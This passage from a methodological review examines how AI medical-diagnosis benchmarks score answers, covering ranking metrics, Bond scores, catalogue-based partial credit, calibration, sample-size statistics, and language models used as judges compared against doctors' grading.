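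Scoring against a single reference diagnosis treats every other answer as equally wrong. For topic 5, "pneumonia" scores no better than "broken ankle", even though pneumonia is a sensible suspicion and a broken ankle is absurd. Partial credit can reduce this problem, but someone still has to decide how close each answer is. A model is also marked wrong if it gives the most likely diagnosis for a patient who turns out to have a less likely one.

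Accepting a set of answers avoids some of this. TREC came close to doing so by telling assessors not to look for a single correct answer. A set works well when the answers differ only in name or level of detail, such as "pulmonary embolism" and "acute pulmonary embolism". Accepting different diseases is riskier, because it brings back the TREC problem of giving full marks for pneumonia alone. Each added answer also makes the test easier, so the makers have to limit the set.

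The third option is to keep the experts' disagreement and score against it. Suppose ten doctors read topic 5, and seven say pulmonary embolism, two say pneumonia and one says heart failure. A model could earn 0.7 for the first answer, 0.2 for the second and 0.1 for the third. A majority vote discards this disagreement, and *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that ignoring it can hide expertise. If only the majority answer counted as correct, another doctor with the same habits as these ten would be marked right just 70 percent of the time. If doctors were evenly split among four diagnoses, an expert would match any one of them a quarter of the time, no better than someone choosing among the four at random.

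But a distribution over experts measures what doctors believe, and doctors can all make the same mistake. The conference experts in the INTERNIST-1 test missed eight of the 43 diagnoses. A program that found one of those eight could have lost points under this system for disagreeing with them. Collecting expert opinions also takes a lot of time. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* took a median of 29 minutes per question. At that pace, two opinions on each of 319 questions would take about 300 hours, and ten opinions on each MedQA question would take more than 6,000.

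A benchmark of real patients would ideally record both the proven diagnosis and the experts' opinions. The proven diagnosis shows whether a model found the disease, and the experts' opinions show whether a reader could have been expected to find it from the text. The benchmark could then distinguish between missing a diagnosis that nine out of ten doctors made and missing one that no doctor made. For topic 5, only the experts' opinions are possible, because the woman is invented and there is no scan to consult.

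## How an answer is turned into a score

Most benchmarks have one reference diagnosis per case, and they need a rule for comparing it with the model's answer. Suppose a model reads topic 5, the case of the breathless woman, and gives this invented list, with the most likely diagnosis first:

1. Pneumonia
2. Heart failure
3. Pulmonary embolism
4. Heart attack
5. Fluid around the lung

If the reference is "pulmonary embolism", the same list can earn nothing, full marks or something in between.

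| Rule | Score for this list | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, first diagnosis only | 0 | 1 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Top-10 accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 1 |
| Bond score | 5 | 5 |
| Partial credit from a disease catalogue | 0.40 | 1 |

### Matching names and counting places

Every rule depends on deciding whether two phrases name the same disease. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models in a simulated oral exam, defines exact and approximate matches. An exact match has the same name as the reference diagnosis or the same code in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases. An approximate match can have a broader code, appear on a list of accepted alternatives, or have a name that a program rates as more than 0.8 similar, where 1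 means identical. If pneumonia were an accepted alternative for topic 5, the first diagnosis on the list above would count as correct.

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which a match appears among the first k diagnoses:

top-k accuracy = (cases with the reference in places 1 to k) / (all cases)

The list above fails when k is 1 or 2 and passes when k is 3 or more. Some studies use a very large k. UCSF's *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025) describes a study, with k set to 25, that compared ChatGPT and Gemini with DXplain, one of the programs from the 1994 test. A correct diagnosis in 25th place then scores the same as one in first place, although few doctors would read that far.

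Reciprocal rank avoids choosing a k. If the correct diagnosis is in place r, the case scores 1/r, or 0 if the diagnosis is missing, and the benchmark averages these values:

mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

This weights first place heavily. Dropping from first to second lowers the score by 0.5, as much as dropping from second place off the list. NDCG, the measure TREC used, penalizes lower ranks less and would give the list above 0.5 instead of 0.33.

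The choice of k in top-k accuracy can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A puts the correct diagnosis first in 50 of 100 cases and misses it in the rest. Model B puts it first in 40 cases, third in another 40, and misses it in 20. Model A has the higher top-1 accuracy, 50 percent to 40 percent, but model B has the higher top-3 accuracy, 80 percent to 50 percent. Model B also has a slightly higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.53 to 0.50. Model A better suits a doctor who will act on a single answer, while model B better suits one who wants a list of things to rule out.

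### The Bond score

The Bond score gives credit for coming close. It goes back to Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, who tested four diagnostic programs on 20 cases from the NEJM and a self-assessment course for doctors. DXplain and a program called Isabel tied for the best mean score, 3.45 out of 5. Kanjee and colleagues adapted the scale for their test of GPT-4, and Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, set out the adapted version:

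| Score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have been helpful |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to be helpful |
| 0 | Nothing close |

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) uses the same five values, with no score of 1, so a list with one related but useless suggestion still gets 40 percent of the maximum.

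The score does not depend on where the correct diagnosis appears in the list. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, and published some of the lists. For a patient with neurosyphilis, a syphilis infection of the nervous system, GPT-4 listed "syphilis" tenth of twelve diagnoses and received a 5. In another case, Llama ranked the correct diagnosis, Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a rare disease of immune cells, first and also received a 5. Under reciprocal rank, these lists would have scored 0.1 and 1. A strict grader might also have given GPT-4 a 4, since "syphilis" is broader than the reference diagnosis.

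An average Bond score can suggest that a model finds the diagnosis more often than it does. GPT-4's mean of 4.2 in the Kanjee study is 84 percent of the maximum score of 5, but only 45 of its 70 lists contained the diagnosis. Those 45 lists earned 225 of the roughly 294 points GPT-4 received, so the 25 lists without the diagnosis must have averaged about 2.8. An average also treats the step from 3 to 4 as worth the same as the step from 4 to 5, and nobody has shown that it is.

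Some researchers avoid averaging by setting a pass mark. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports the share of answers that scored 4 or 5. This is easier to interpret, but it counts a "very close" answer as fully correct. For topic 5, a list that includes a clot in the leg but not one in the lung might pass.

### Partial credit from a disease catalogue

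A catalogue can replace the grader's sense of what is close. ICD-10 is arranged as a tree, with chapters such as diseases of the circulatory system, sections within each chapter, categories within each section, and often subcategories below those. *H-DDx* gives credit for the branches that an answer shares with the reference. It adds to each diagnosis all the branches above it, and then calculates

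precision = shared entries / entries from the model's list

recall = shared entries / entries from the reference

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

(For a whole benchmark, it averages precision and recall over the cases before combining them.)

"Pulmonary embolism" produces three entries down to the category level: itself, its section and the circulatory chapter. The five diagnoses in the running example produce twelve different entries, including those three. Precision is therefore 3/12 and recall is 3/3, which gives a score of 0.40, whereas the correct diagnosis alone would have scored 1.

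The distance between two diagnoses in ICD-10 often doesn't reflect how closely they are related medically. An answer of only "pulmonary hypertension" (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) would share two of its three entries with the reference and score 0.67, higher than the list that contains the right answer. "Deep vein thrombosis" is in a different section and would score only 0.33, although a clot in the leg is the probable source of the clot in the lung. "Pneumonia" is in the respiratory chapter and would score 0.

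Software also has to give each diagnosis a code before scoring can start. In *H-DDx*, GPT-4o chose the same code as clinicians for 93.1 percent of 101 diagnoses. *H-DDx* argues that the mistakes were harmless near misses, but one coded "transient fatigue" as fatigue caused by heat, which is in a different chapter of the coding system.

*H-DDx* tested 22 models on invented DDXPlus patients. One of them, a small medical model called MediPhi, ranked 20th by top-5 accuracy, at 66.6 percent, but second by the catalogue score, at 0.353. The paper takes this as evidence that ordinary scoring undervalues medical models whose diagnoses are close to correct.

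Another explanation is that top-5 accuracy measured whether the model's list included the one disease the patient was supposed to have, while the catalogue score compared the list with the whole differential diagnosis that DDXPlus provides. One patient had bronchiectasis, in which damaged airways stay permanently widened. GPT-4o named it and MediPhi didn't, yet MediPhi scored 0.57 and GPT-4o 0.21. Much of MediPhi's score came from three of its five diagnoses (bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer), which fully matched other diseases in the DDXPlus differential. The models' scores were also very close, with only 0.004 between second and fifth place.

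### Strict and lenient rules

Stricter matching can also reverse the ranking of two models, even when the rule and the reference stay the same. Zhan and colleagues label each match as full, core or partial, and report results for 2,500 cases under two standards. When full and core matches both counted, their own model was right in 37.1 percent of cases and HealthGPT-Pro-27B in 34.5 percent. When only full matches counted, HealthGPT-Pro-27B led by 18.1 percent to 15.3 percent, and GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 16.3 percentage points to 1.2.

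Questions with several correct options raise a similar problem, because an answer can be partly right. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, known in North America as the Merck Manual. Each case has select-all-that-apply questions on the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. According to a summary by Peter Attia MD, a health website, the models were about 75 percent accurate on the differential diagnosis when partly correct answers earned credit. When only fully correct answers counted, every model failed more than 80 percent of the time.

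Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. This may be true, but the failure rate is weak evidence for it. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only

0.75⁶ = 0.18

or 18 percent of the time. Its failure rate is then 82 percent without any tendency to settle early.

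The paper also combines five kinds of question into one score. It plots a model's five accuracies as the corners of a pentagon and divides the area by that of a perfect pentagon. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the pentagon, this is

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Rao and colleagues recommend this score because it separated the models more widely than overall accuracy did. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. But if a model is equally accurate on all five, the formula squares its accuracy. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, so most of the extra separation probably comes from the change in scale. The two measures ranked the models almost identically.

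### Long lists and dangerous omissions

Top-k accuracy and the Bond score don't penalise a model for wrong diagnoses, so listing more diagnoses, up to the length limit, can only help its score. Isabel can list up to 100 conditions, according to *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*. The simplest remedy is a maximum length, such as the ten diagnoses that Buckley and colleagues allow in CPC-Bench.

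Zhan and colleagues also use a score that falls with each unsupported diagnosis. If the model gives n diagnoses, the reference has m, and the matches are worth s in total, then

score = s / (αn + βm), where α + β = 1

A larger α increases the penalty for extra diagnoses, and a larger β increases the penalty for missed ones. With both at 0.5, the running example scores 1 / (2.5 + 0.5), or 0.33. The correct diagnosis alone would score 1, and a list of ten that included it would score 0.18. With α at 0.2, the running example's score rises to 0.56. The right setting depends on the use, since a doctor in an emergency department may be willing to read four wrong suggestions to avoid missing a clot.

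But this formula treats all wrong suggestions alike, and some of them are sensible. A reference list can help identify those. For *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, 19 specialists read full conference cases, one specialist per case, and listed five to ten reasonable diagnoses for each. Doctors can also judge a whole list of suggestions. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, three doctors rated lists from doctors and from a program made by Babylon, a British company. A list was "poor" if, for example, it left out the most important conditions or included completely unrelated ones. Two of the judges worked for Babylon, though they didn't know which lists came from its program.

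None of the rules in the first table considers how dangerous a missed disease is. A harm-weighted score does this by counting some cases more than others:

harm-weighted accuracy = (total weight of the cases diagnosed correctly) / (total weight of all cases)

Suppose a test has 90 patients with minor illnesses and 10 with pulmonary embolism. Model A correctly diagnoses 88 of the minor illnesses and 2 of the embolisms, and model B correctly diagnoses 78 and 9. A has the higher ordinary accuracy, 90 percent to 87. If each embolism counts ten times as much as a minor illness, A scores 108/190, or 57 percent, and B scores 168/190, or 88 percent. Somebody has to choose the weights, and doctors may disagree about them, but ordinary accuracy also uses weights, all set to 1.

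Graders can also mark dangerous answers directly. *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders in Simulated General Surgery* uses a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 is a "Critical Fail" for a clinically dangerous answer. Nine graders, including three surgeons, scored six models on three cases. None of their 162 ratings was a 0, which the study calls a "meaningful safety floor". That claim is too strong, because the six models gave only 18 answers in total. Even if those answers were independent, seeing no dangerous ones would be compatible with a true rate as high as 15 percent.

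### Confidence and undecided cases

A ranked list also doesn't show how sure the model is. The ranking in the running example would be the same whether the model gave pneumonia a probability of 35 percent and pulmonary embolism 20 percent, or pneumonia 95 percent and pulmonary embolism 1 percent. A 20 percent chance of pulmonary embolism is a strong reason to order a scan, much stronger than a 1 percent chance.

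If a model states probabilities, a benchmark can test its calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often its diagnoses are right. When a well-calibrated model gives its first diagnosis a probability of 80 percent, that diagnosis is right about 80 percent of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the cases into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in 100 cases and right in 60 of them, and 50 percent confident in another 100 and right in 50. The gaps are 30 points and 0, so the error is 15 points.

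A model can be well calibrated and still not very useful. If it is right in half of all cases and always states 50 percent, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell the good answers from the bad ones. The Brier score also rewards a model for telling them apart:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. In the running example, an 80 percent probability for pneumonia would score 0.64 and a 40 percent probability would score 0.16. A model that always states 50 percent scores 0.25.

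Most benchmarks also give a model no reason to call a case undecided. Zhan and colleagues let their model hand a case over to a human, but a handover counts as zero in their accuracy figures, the same as a wrong diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* likewise gave its three unanswered questions a Bond score of 0. Under such rules a guess can never score less than no answer, so the best strategy for a model is always to guess.

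Subtracting points for wrong answers changes this. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "undecided" earns 0, a model that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

p > c / (1 + c)

A model should answer when its confidence is above 50 percent if the penalty c for a wrong answer is 1, and above 80 percent if c is 4. Benchmark designers can therefore choose how cautious models should be, as long as they tell the models the penalty.

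### How many cases are enough

Even with a good rule, a score depends on which cases happened to be in the test. If the cases are a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. For 50 percent on 20 cases the margin is 22 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. For 80 percent on the 377 differential diagnosis cases in CPC-Bench, it is 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

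The formula works badly close to 100 percent. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5 answered 59 of 62 difficult questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam correctly, with an interval from 89.8 to 100 percent. The formula actually gives an upper limit of 100.5 percent, and even 100 percent can't be GPT-5's true accuracy, because it got three questions wrong. Wilson's interval, which works better for small samples, runs from about 87 to 98 percent.

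No scoring formula corrects for differences in the kind of case, so which program looks clearly better can depend on the set of cases a researcher uses. In the study that describes Isabel's long lists, Isabel found the expert's diagnosis in 22 of 74 Afghan cases, while a rival program called Memem7 found it in 40. On 46 cases from another source, Coliquio, Isabel found it in 34 and Memem7 in 15.

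Running the same cases again does little to reduce the margin of error. In *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, Litwin and Parente (2026) tested the model on 20 NEJM case challenges, each with six possible answers. They ran every case ten times in September and October 2024. Claude was right in 99 of the 200 trials, or 49.5 percent. It got nine cases right every time, ten cases wrong every time, and one case right nine times out of ten.

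If the 200 trials were independent, the margin would be 7 points. In fact they contain hardly more information than 20 trials would. The variance of the average has two parts:

variance = B/n + W/(n × r)

B is how much accuracy varies between cases, W is how much the result varies between runs of the same case, n is the number of cases, and r is the number of runs. For Claude, B is about 0.25 and W is about 0.005. Extra runs shrink only the part of the margin that comes from W, which is already tiny, so the margin stays at about 22 points even after a thousand runs.

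The small number of cases also matters for the paper's other results. Litwin and Parente report that Claude was right in 74.1 percent of trials on cases that more than a quarter of NEJM readers had solved, but in only 12.5 percent on the harder ones. There were only eight harder cases, so 12.5 percent means Claude solved one. The readers averaged 27.4 percent. Litwin and Parente's comparison with them does account for the repeats, and puts Claude's odds of a correct answer at 2.79 times the readers', with an interval from 1.09 to 7.01. Claude was probably better than the typical reader, but the study can't show by how much. The large number of readers, a median of 7,576 per case, doesn't help much because they all answered the same 20 cases.

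Rao and colleagues ran each of their 29 cases three times and tested differences in the pentagon score using only the variation between runs. The best model, Grok 4, ranged from 0.77 to 0.79, so it would probably score similarly on the same 29 cases but could do noticeably better or worse on another 29. Their separate comparison of accuracy, which matched the models question by question, is more informative.

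### Comparing two models on the same cases

Matching helps because some cases are hard for every model. If two models take the same test, the cases that both solve or both miss don't show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b is the number of cases that only the first model solved and c the number that only the second solved, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

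Suppose one model solves 302 of the 377 CPC-Bench cases and another solves 290. If the models had been tested on separate sets of cases, this difference would be too small to show which is better, with a z of about 1.1. But if, on the same cases, the first model alone solved 20 and the second alone solved 8, z is 12/√28, or 2.3, which is fairly good evidence that the first is better. If the split were 40 to 28, the difference would still be 12 cases, but z would be only 1.5. Benchmark developers should therefore publish results for each case, because the totals don't show how many cases only one model solved.

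Buckley, Crowe and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare Llama and GPT-4 on the 70 conference cases from the Kanjee study. Llama's list included the final diagnosis in 49 cases and GPT-4's in 45. The P value was 0.35, so if the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. That value would result if only Llama's list included the diagnosis in 11 cases and only GPT-4's did in 7. The researchers describe the models as performing on par, but with so few cases on which they differed, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

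Comparing results case by case can also show that programs have different strengths. In the comparison that UCSF describes, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis more often than either language model across 36 cases, but the language models found six of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed.

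## Language models as graders of diagnoses

Doctors graded the answers by hand in the early tests of GPT-4, but a benchmark with hundreds of cases and a dozen models produces thousands of lists of diagnoses. Many researchers now use another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to grade them, so the judge's mistakes affect the scores.

### From two diagnoses to a verdict

A judge receives the reference diagnosis, the answer to grade and written instructions, and returns a score, usually with a short reason. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prints the full instructions for its test, which uses real emergency patients with chest pain. The judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5.

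The reference is the hospital's list of discharge diagnoses, which covers every problem treated during the stay, so the judge first picks out the entry that explains the chest pain. It then scores the submitted list from 1 to 5. A list with the right cause as its main diagnosis gets a 4 or 5, and both scores count as correct. A list with the right cause only as a secondary diagnosis gets a 3. Otherwise, the list gets a 2 if its main diagnosis would call for similar emergency care and a 1 if it would not. The judge writes a one-sentence justification and puts the score on the last line, where a program can read it.

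The instructions describe every list as an emergency doctor's, which hides whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge also receives the list without the model's reasoning. Under this rubric, the previous section's list, with pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism third, would get a 3.

Simpler programs grade diagnoses badly. Wu and colleagues had a doctor score 400 lists of diagnoses, then compared several automatic methods with the doctor's scores. The best measure of shared words had a correlation of 0.53 with the doctor's scores, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the language model had 0.74. Under a measure of shared words, a correct answer could score zero if it used an abbreviation instead of the disease's full name. One list missed a pulmonary embolism but repeated the patient's other illnesses, so it contained 75 percent of the words in the reference even though the doctor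 gave it the lowest possible score.

### Answers on which judges split

A judge has little trouble with synonyms. The hard cases are answers that are medically connected to the reference without being the same thing. If the reference for topic 5 is "pulmonary embolism", these answers get progressively harder to grade:

| Answer | Relation to the reference | What a grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
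| PE | Abbreviation | Almost nothing |
| Venous thromboembolism | Broader term | Whether the lung has to be mentioned |
| Pulmonary infarction | Complication | Whether naming the damaged lung implies the clot that damaged it |
| Deep vein thrombosis | Cause | Whether finding the source is enough when the dangerous part is missing |

The instructions can settle such questions, but the result depends on which instructions the grader follows. In the chest-pain test, a list with "deep vein thrombosis" and no mention of the lung would get a 1, because the rubric gives the lowest score to any list that omits a life-threatening diagnosis. On the Bond scale, the same list could reasonably get a 3 or a 4.

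The instructions sometimes contradict themselves. The chest-pain rubric gives a 3 to an answer that confuses two variants of a disease, and its example is unstable angina and NSTEMI. Poor blood supply to the heart causes both, but in NSTEMI, a type of heart attack, some of the heart muscle has died. The rubric also counts NSTEMI among the life-threatening diagnoses that a list must name to avoid a 1. If the reference is NSTEMI and the answer is "unstable angina", one rule gives a 3 and the other a 1, so two judges could both follow the instructions and disagree.

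*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* reports a more surprising score, from an experiment in which GPT-5 saw only the first words of each case. A 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 suggested three causes, two of which mentioned atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. She actually had a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a rare complication of a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The judge gave the list a 5, which is meant for lists that contain the actual diagnosis. The paper calls this borderline, but the answer would not have led a doctor to look for the hole.

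### Agreement with doctors

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, published in September 2026 by a team that includes several makers of CPC-Bench, is the broadest test of medical judges so far. It presents GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that doctors gave to answers in seven earlier studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, but only 11 physicians graded them.

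The team gave the same answers and rubrics to eight language models and compared their scores with the doctors' scores. The answers came from five tasks. Two of them, the NEJM conferences and a set of real emergency patients from a Boston hospital, use the Bond score. The Landmark cases use a 19-point rubric that includes points for reasoning, the Grey Matters cases test decisions about treatment and further tests, and the NEJM Healer task involves grading written consultation notes.

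The table shows how often each judge agreed with the doctors, with kappa in brackets. The last column shows how often the doctors agreed with one another.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM conferences | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Landmark cases | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 67% (0.92) |
| Grey Matters | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 95% (0.90) |
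| NEJM Healer | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency patients | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 88% (0.66) |

On three of the five tasks, the best of these judges agreed with the doctors at least as often as the doctors agreed with each other, but none did so on all five. The five smaller models were mostly worse, though Google's Gemma-3-12B tied with GPT-5 on the conferences at 87 percent. It scored only 17 percent on Grey Matters, so a judge that works well on one task can be useless on another.

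The agreement percentages include scores that are close but not identical. Two Bond scores agree if they are within one point, so a 5 (the actual diagnosis) agrees with a 4 (something very close). A judge that gave every list a 4 without reading it would agree with the doctors on every list they had scored 3 or higher. On the other three tasks, two scores agree if they are within 10 percent of the maximum, half the margin allowed for Bond scores. This narrower margin is partly why the Landmark percentages are so low.

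Kappa is a better guide here. The version in the table penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement, and the judge that always answers 4 gets a kappa of 0. The doctors had their lowest percentage agreement on the Landmark cases, 67 percent, but their highest kappa, 0.92, so they ranked the answers in nearly the same order and differed by a point or two out of 19. Claude and GPT-5 still did badly on these cases.

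The comparison also slightly favours the judges. Where several doctors had scored an answer, the team compared the judge with the doctors' agreed or average score, but compared the doctors with one another individually. An average is less erratic than one person's opinion, so it is easier to match. This may explain why Claude agreed with the doctors on the emergency patients more often than they agreed with one another.

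### Strict and lenient judges

The judges also gave different scores to the same answers under the same rubric. On the Landmark cases, Gemini gave an average of 74 percent of the available points, as did the doctors, while GPT-5 gave 59 percent and Claude 57 percent. If one research group used Gemini to grade its model and another used Claude, a 17-point gap could appear between two equally good models.

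A judge's strictness varies by task, so adding a fixed number of points to its scores would not correct for it. Claude was the harshest of the three on the conferences, averaging 71 percent compared with the doctors' 88 percent. On the emergency patients it was the most lenient, averaging 82 percent compared with the doctors' 78 percent.

Combining the three judges didn't help much either. Their average score agreed with the doctors on 83 percent of the conference answers, less than GPT-5's score did alone. Averaging cancels errors that go in opposite directions, but all three judges were too strict on the conference answers.

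### Training a judge on a few cases

The same team then tried to train a judge to score answers as doctors do. They built this judge, PrecepTron, by further training Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on answers that doctors had scored. The training leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustable numbers for each rubric, so it needs only 2 to 46 cases per task. PrecepTron runs on a single graphics processor, so a hospital can grade answers about its own patients without sending their data to an outside company.

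Answers from good models mostly earn high scores, so a judge can learn to give high scores to everything. To prevent this, the team repeated the rarer examples with low and middling scores during training, up to five times each. Without this step, kappa on the Healer notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although percentage agreement hardly changed.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
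| NEJM conferences | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) |
| Landmark cases | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) |
| Grey Matters | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) |
| NEJM Healer | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) |
| Emergency patients | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) |

Training improved the judge, except for the lower kappa on the emergency patients. Changing the prompt was much less reliable. Adding five scored examples lowered agreement on the Healer notes from 76 to 67 percent, and using a program that searches for better instructions lowered agreement on Grey Matters from 72 to 63 percent.

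*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* concludes that PrecepTron matches or beats much larger models. It does by percentage, averaging 81 percent over the five tasks, compared with 79 percent for Gemini and 72 percent for Claude. By kappa, however, it averages 0.74, slightly below Gemini's 0.75. Its kappa of 0.80 on the Healer notes also seems to have been lucky, since three separate training runs averaged 0.72. It would be fairer to say that a small model with a little training can grade about as well as the best large one, which is still very useful.

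The improvement was largest on the Landmark cases, where there is the least evidence for it. PrecepTron learned from 93 answers to two of these cases and was tested on 185 answers to only four others. Having many answers to each case helps show how well it grades those four cases, but not how well it would grade a new one.

### Repeating five studies without the doctors

If PrecepTron has learned how a panel grades, it should reach the same conclusions as the panel. The team used it to rescore the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on, and the main finding of each study held up:

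- GPT-4 did well on the NEJM conferences, as Kanjee and colleagues had found.
- The chatbot, the senior doctors and the trainees in a 2024 study by Cabral and colleagues came out in the same order for the quality of their notes.
- GPT-4 did as well as or better than doctors using conventional resources, on diagnosis in one study by Goh and colleagues and on treatment decisions in another.
- In the emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues, accuracy rose between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital, and OpenAI's o1 kept pace with the doctors.

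This is good evidence that PrecepTron can stand in for these panels, but it doesn't independently confirm the studies' findings, because PrecepTron learned from the same panels' scores. If the doctors who graded GPT-4 were too lenient, PrecepTron would have learned the same leniency and confirmed their result. The paper acknowledges this. A stronger check would train a judge on one panel's scores and test whether its grades support another panel's conclusions.

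The method does let researchers grade a new model by an old panel's standard. With a new panel, they couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or more lenient doctors.

### Two judges in use

CPC-Bench uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a list of diagnoses includes the final diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues tested it on 1,467 lists that three physicians had scored for earlier studies, and it matched their scoring on 86 percent. Its F1, which falls with both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, was 89 percent. For proposed tests and treatments, it agreed with two physicians on 84 percent of 112 plans.

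These figures are respectable, but they measure the judge's performance on lists from earlier studies. Newer models may make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for a judge to recognise.

In the chest-pain study, the judge's correlation of 0.74 is with one emergency doctor, who had 12 years of experience. The 400 lists all came from a single model. At first the judge was too strict, by 0.32 points on average. Of the 155 lists to which the doctor gave a 5, it gave 99 a 4. Wu and colleagues rewrote the rubric to bring the scores closer to the doctor's, with these results:

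| | Doctor | Judge before | Judge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.48 | 3.16 | 3.45 |
| Same score as the doctor | | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Within one point | | 86.5% | 79.8% |
| Correlation with the doctor | | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Lists counted as correct | 58.5% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| Dangerous misses | 29.5% | 28.1% | 27.3% |

The new rubric fixed the average, but the judge made more large errors and its correlation with the doctor fell slightly. The judge did well at the two ends of the scale and badly in the middle. The doctor gave 55 lists a 3, and the judge agreed on only nine of them, scoring 29 lower and 17 higher. The contradiction over unstable angina may have contributed to this.

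Wu and colleagues seem to have measured the improvement on the same 400 lists they had used to revise the rubric, so the judge would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The share of correct lists varied by 12.5 percentage points between the three sets of scores, because it depends on whether a grader gives a borderline list a 3 or a 4. The share of life-threatening diagnoses missed depended less on the judge, varying by only 2.2 points.

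### How a judge's mistakes change a score

A judge that is right 86 percent of the time doesn't simply make scores wrong by 14 points, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out. Suppose a model's true accuracy is p. The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts sensitivity × p of all the answers rightly and (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) wrongly, so

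observed score = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The published figures for CPC-Bench give a rough estimate of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the judge and the doctors disagreed on 14 percent of the lists and F1 was 89 percent, they must have agreed on accepting about 57 percent and rejecting about 29 percent. If half the disagreements were wrong acceptances and half were wrong rejections, sensitivity was 57/64, or 0.89, and specificity was 29/36, or 0.81. The real split could be quite different, but 0.9 and 0.8 are reasonable values for an example.

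With those values, a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent gets

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

and a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent gets

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83

The first score is almost right and the second is 7 points too low, so the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 14. This kind of judge multiplies every gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here, so it understates models' progress by more points as they improve. A perfect model would score 90 percent, and a model that was always wrong would score 20 percent.

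Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second model, this gives (0.83 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 90 percent. But it is difficult to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity precisely enough. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* suggests that doctors score 50 to 100 answers to prepare a judge for a new task. Suppose they score 100 and accept 60 of them, of which the judge also accepts 54. The estimated sensitivity is 0.9, plus or minus about 0.08. Over that range, the corrected score for the second model runs from 81 percent to an impossible 101 percent. Correcting a good judge's scores can therefore require a far larger sample than detecting a bad judge.

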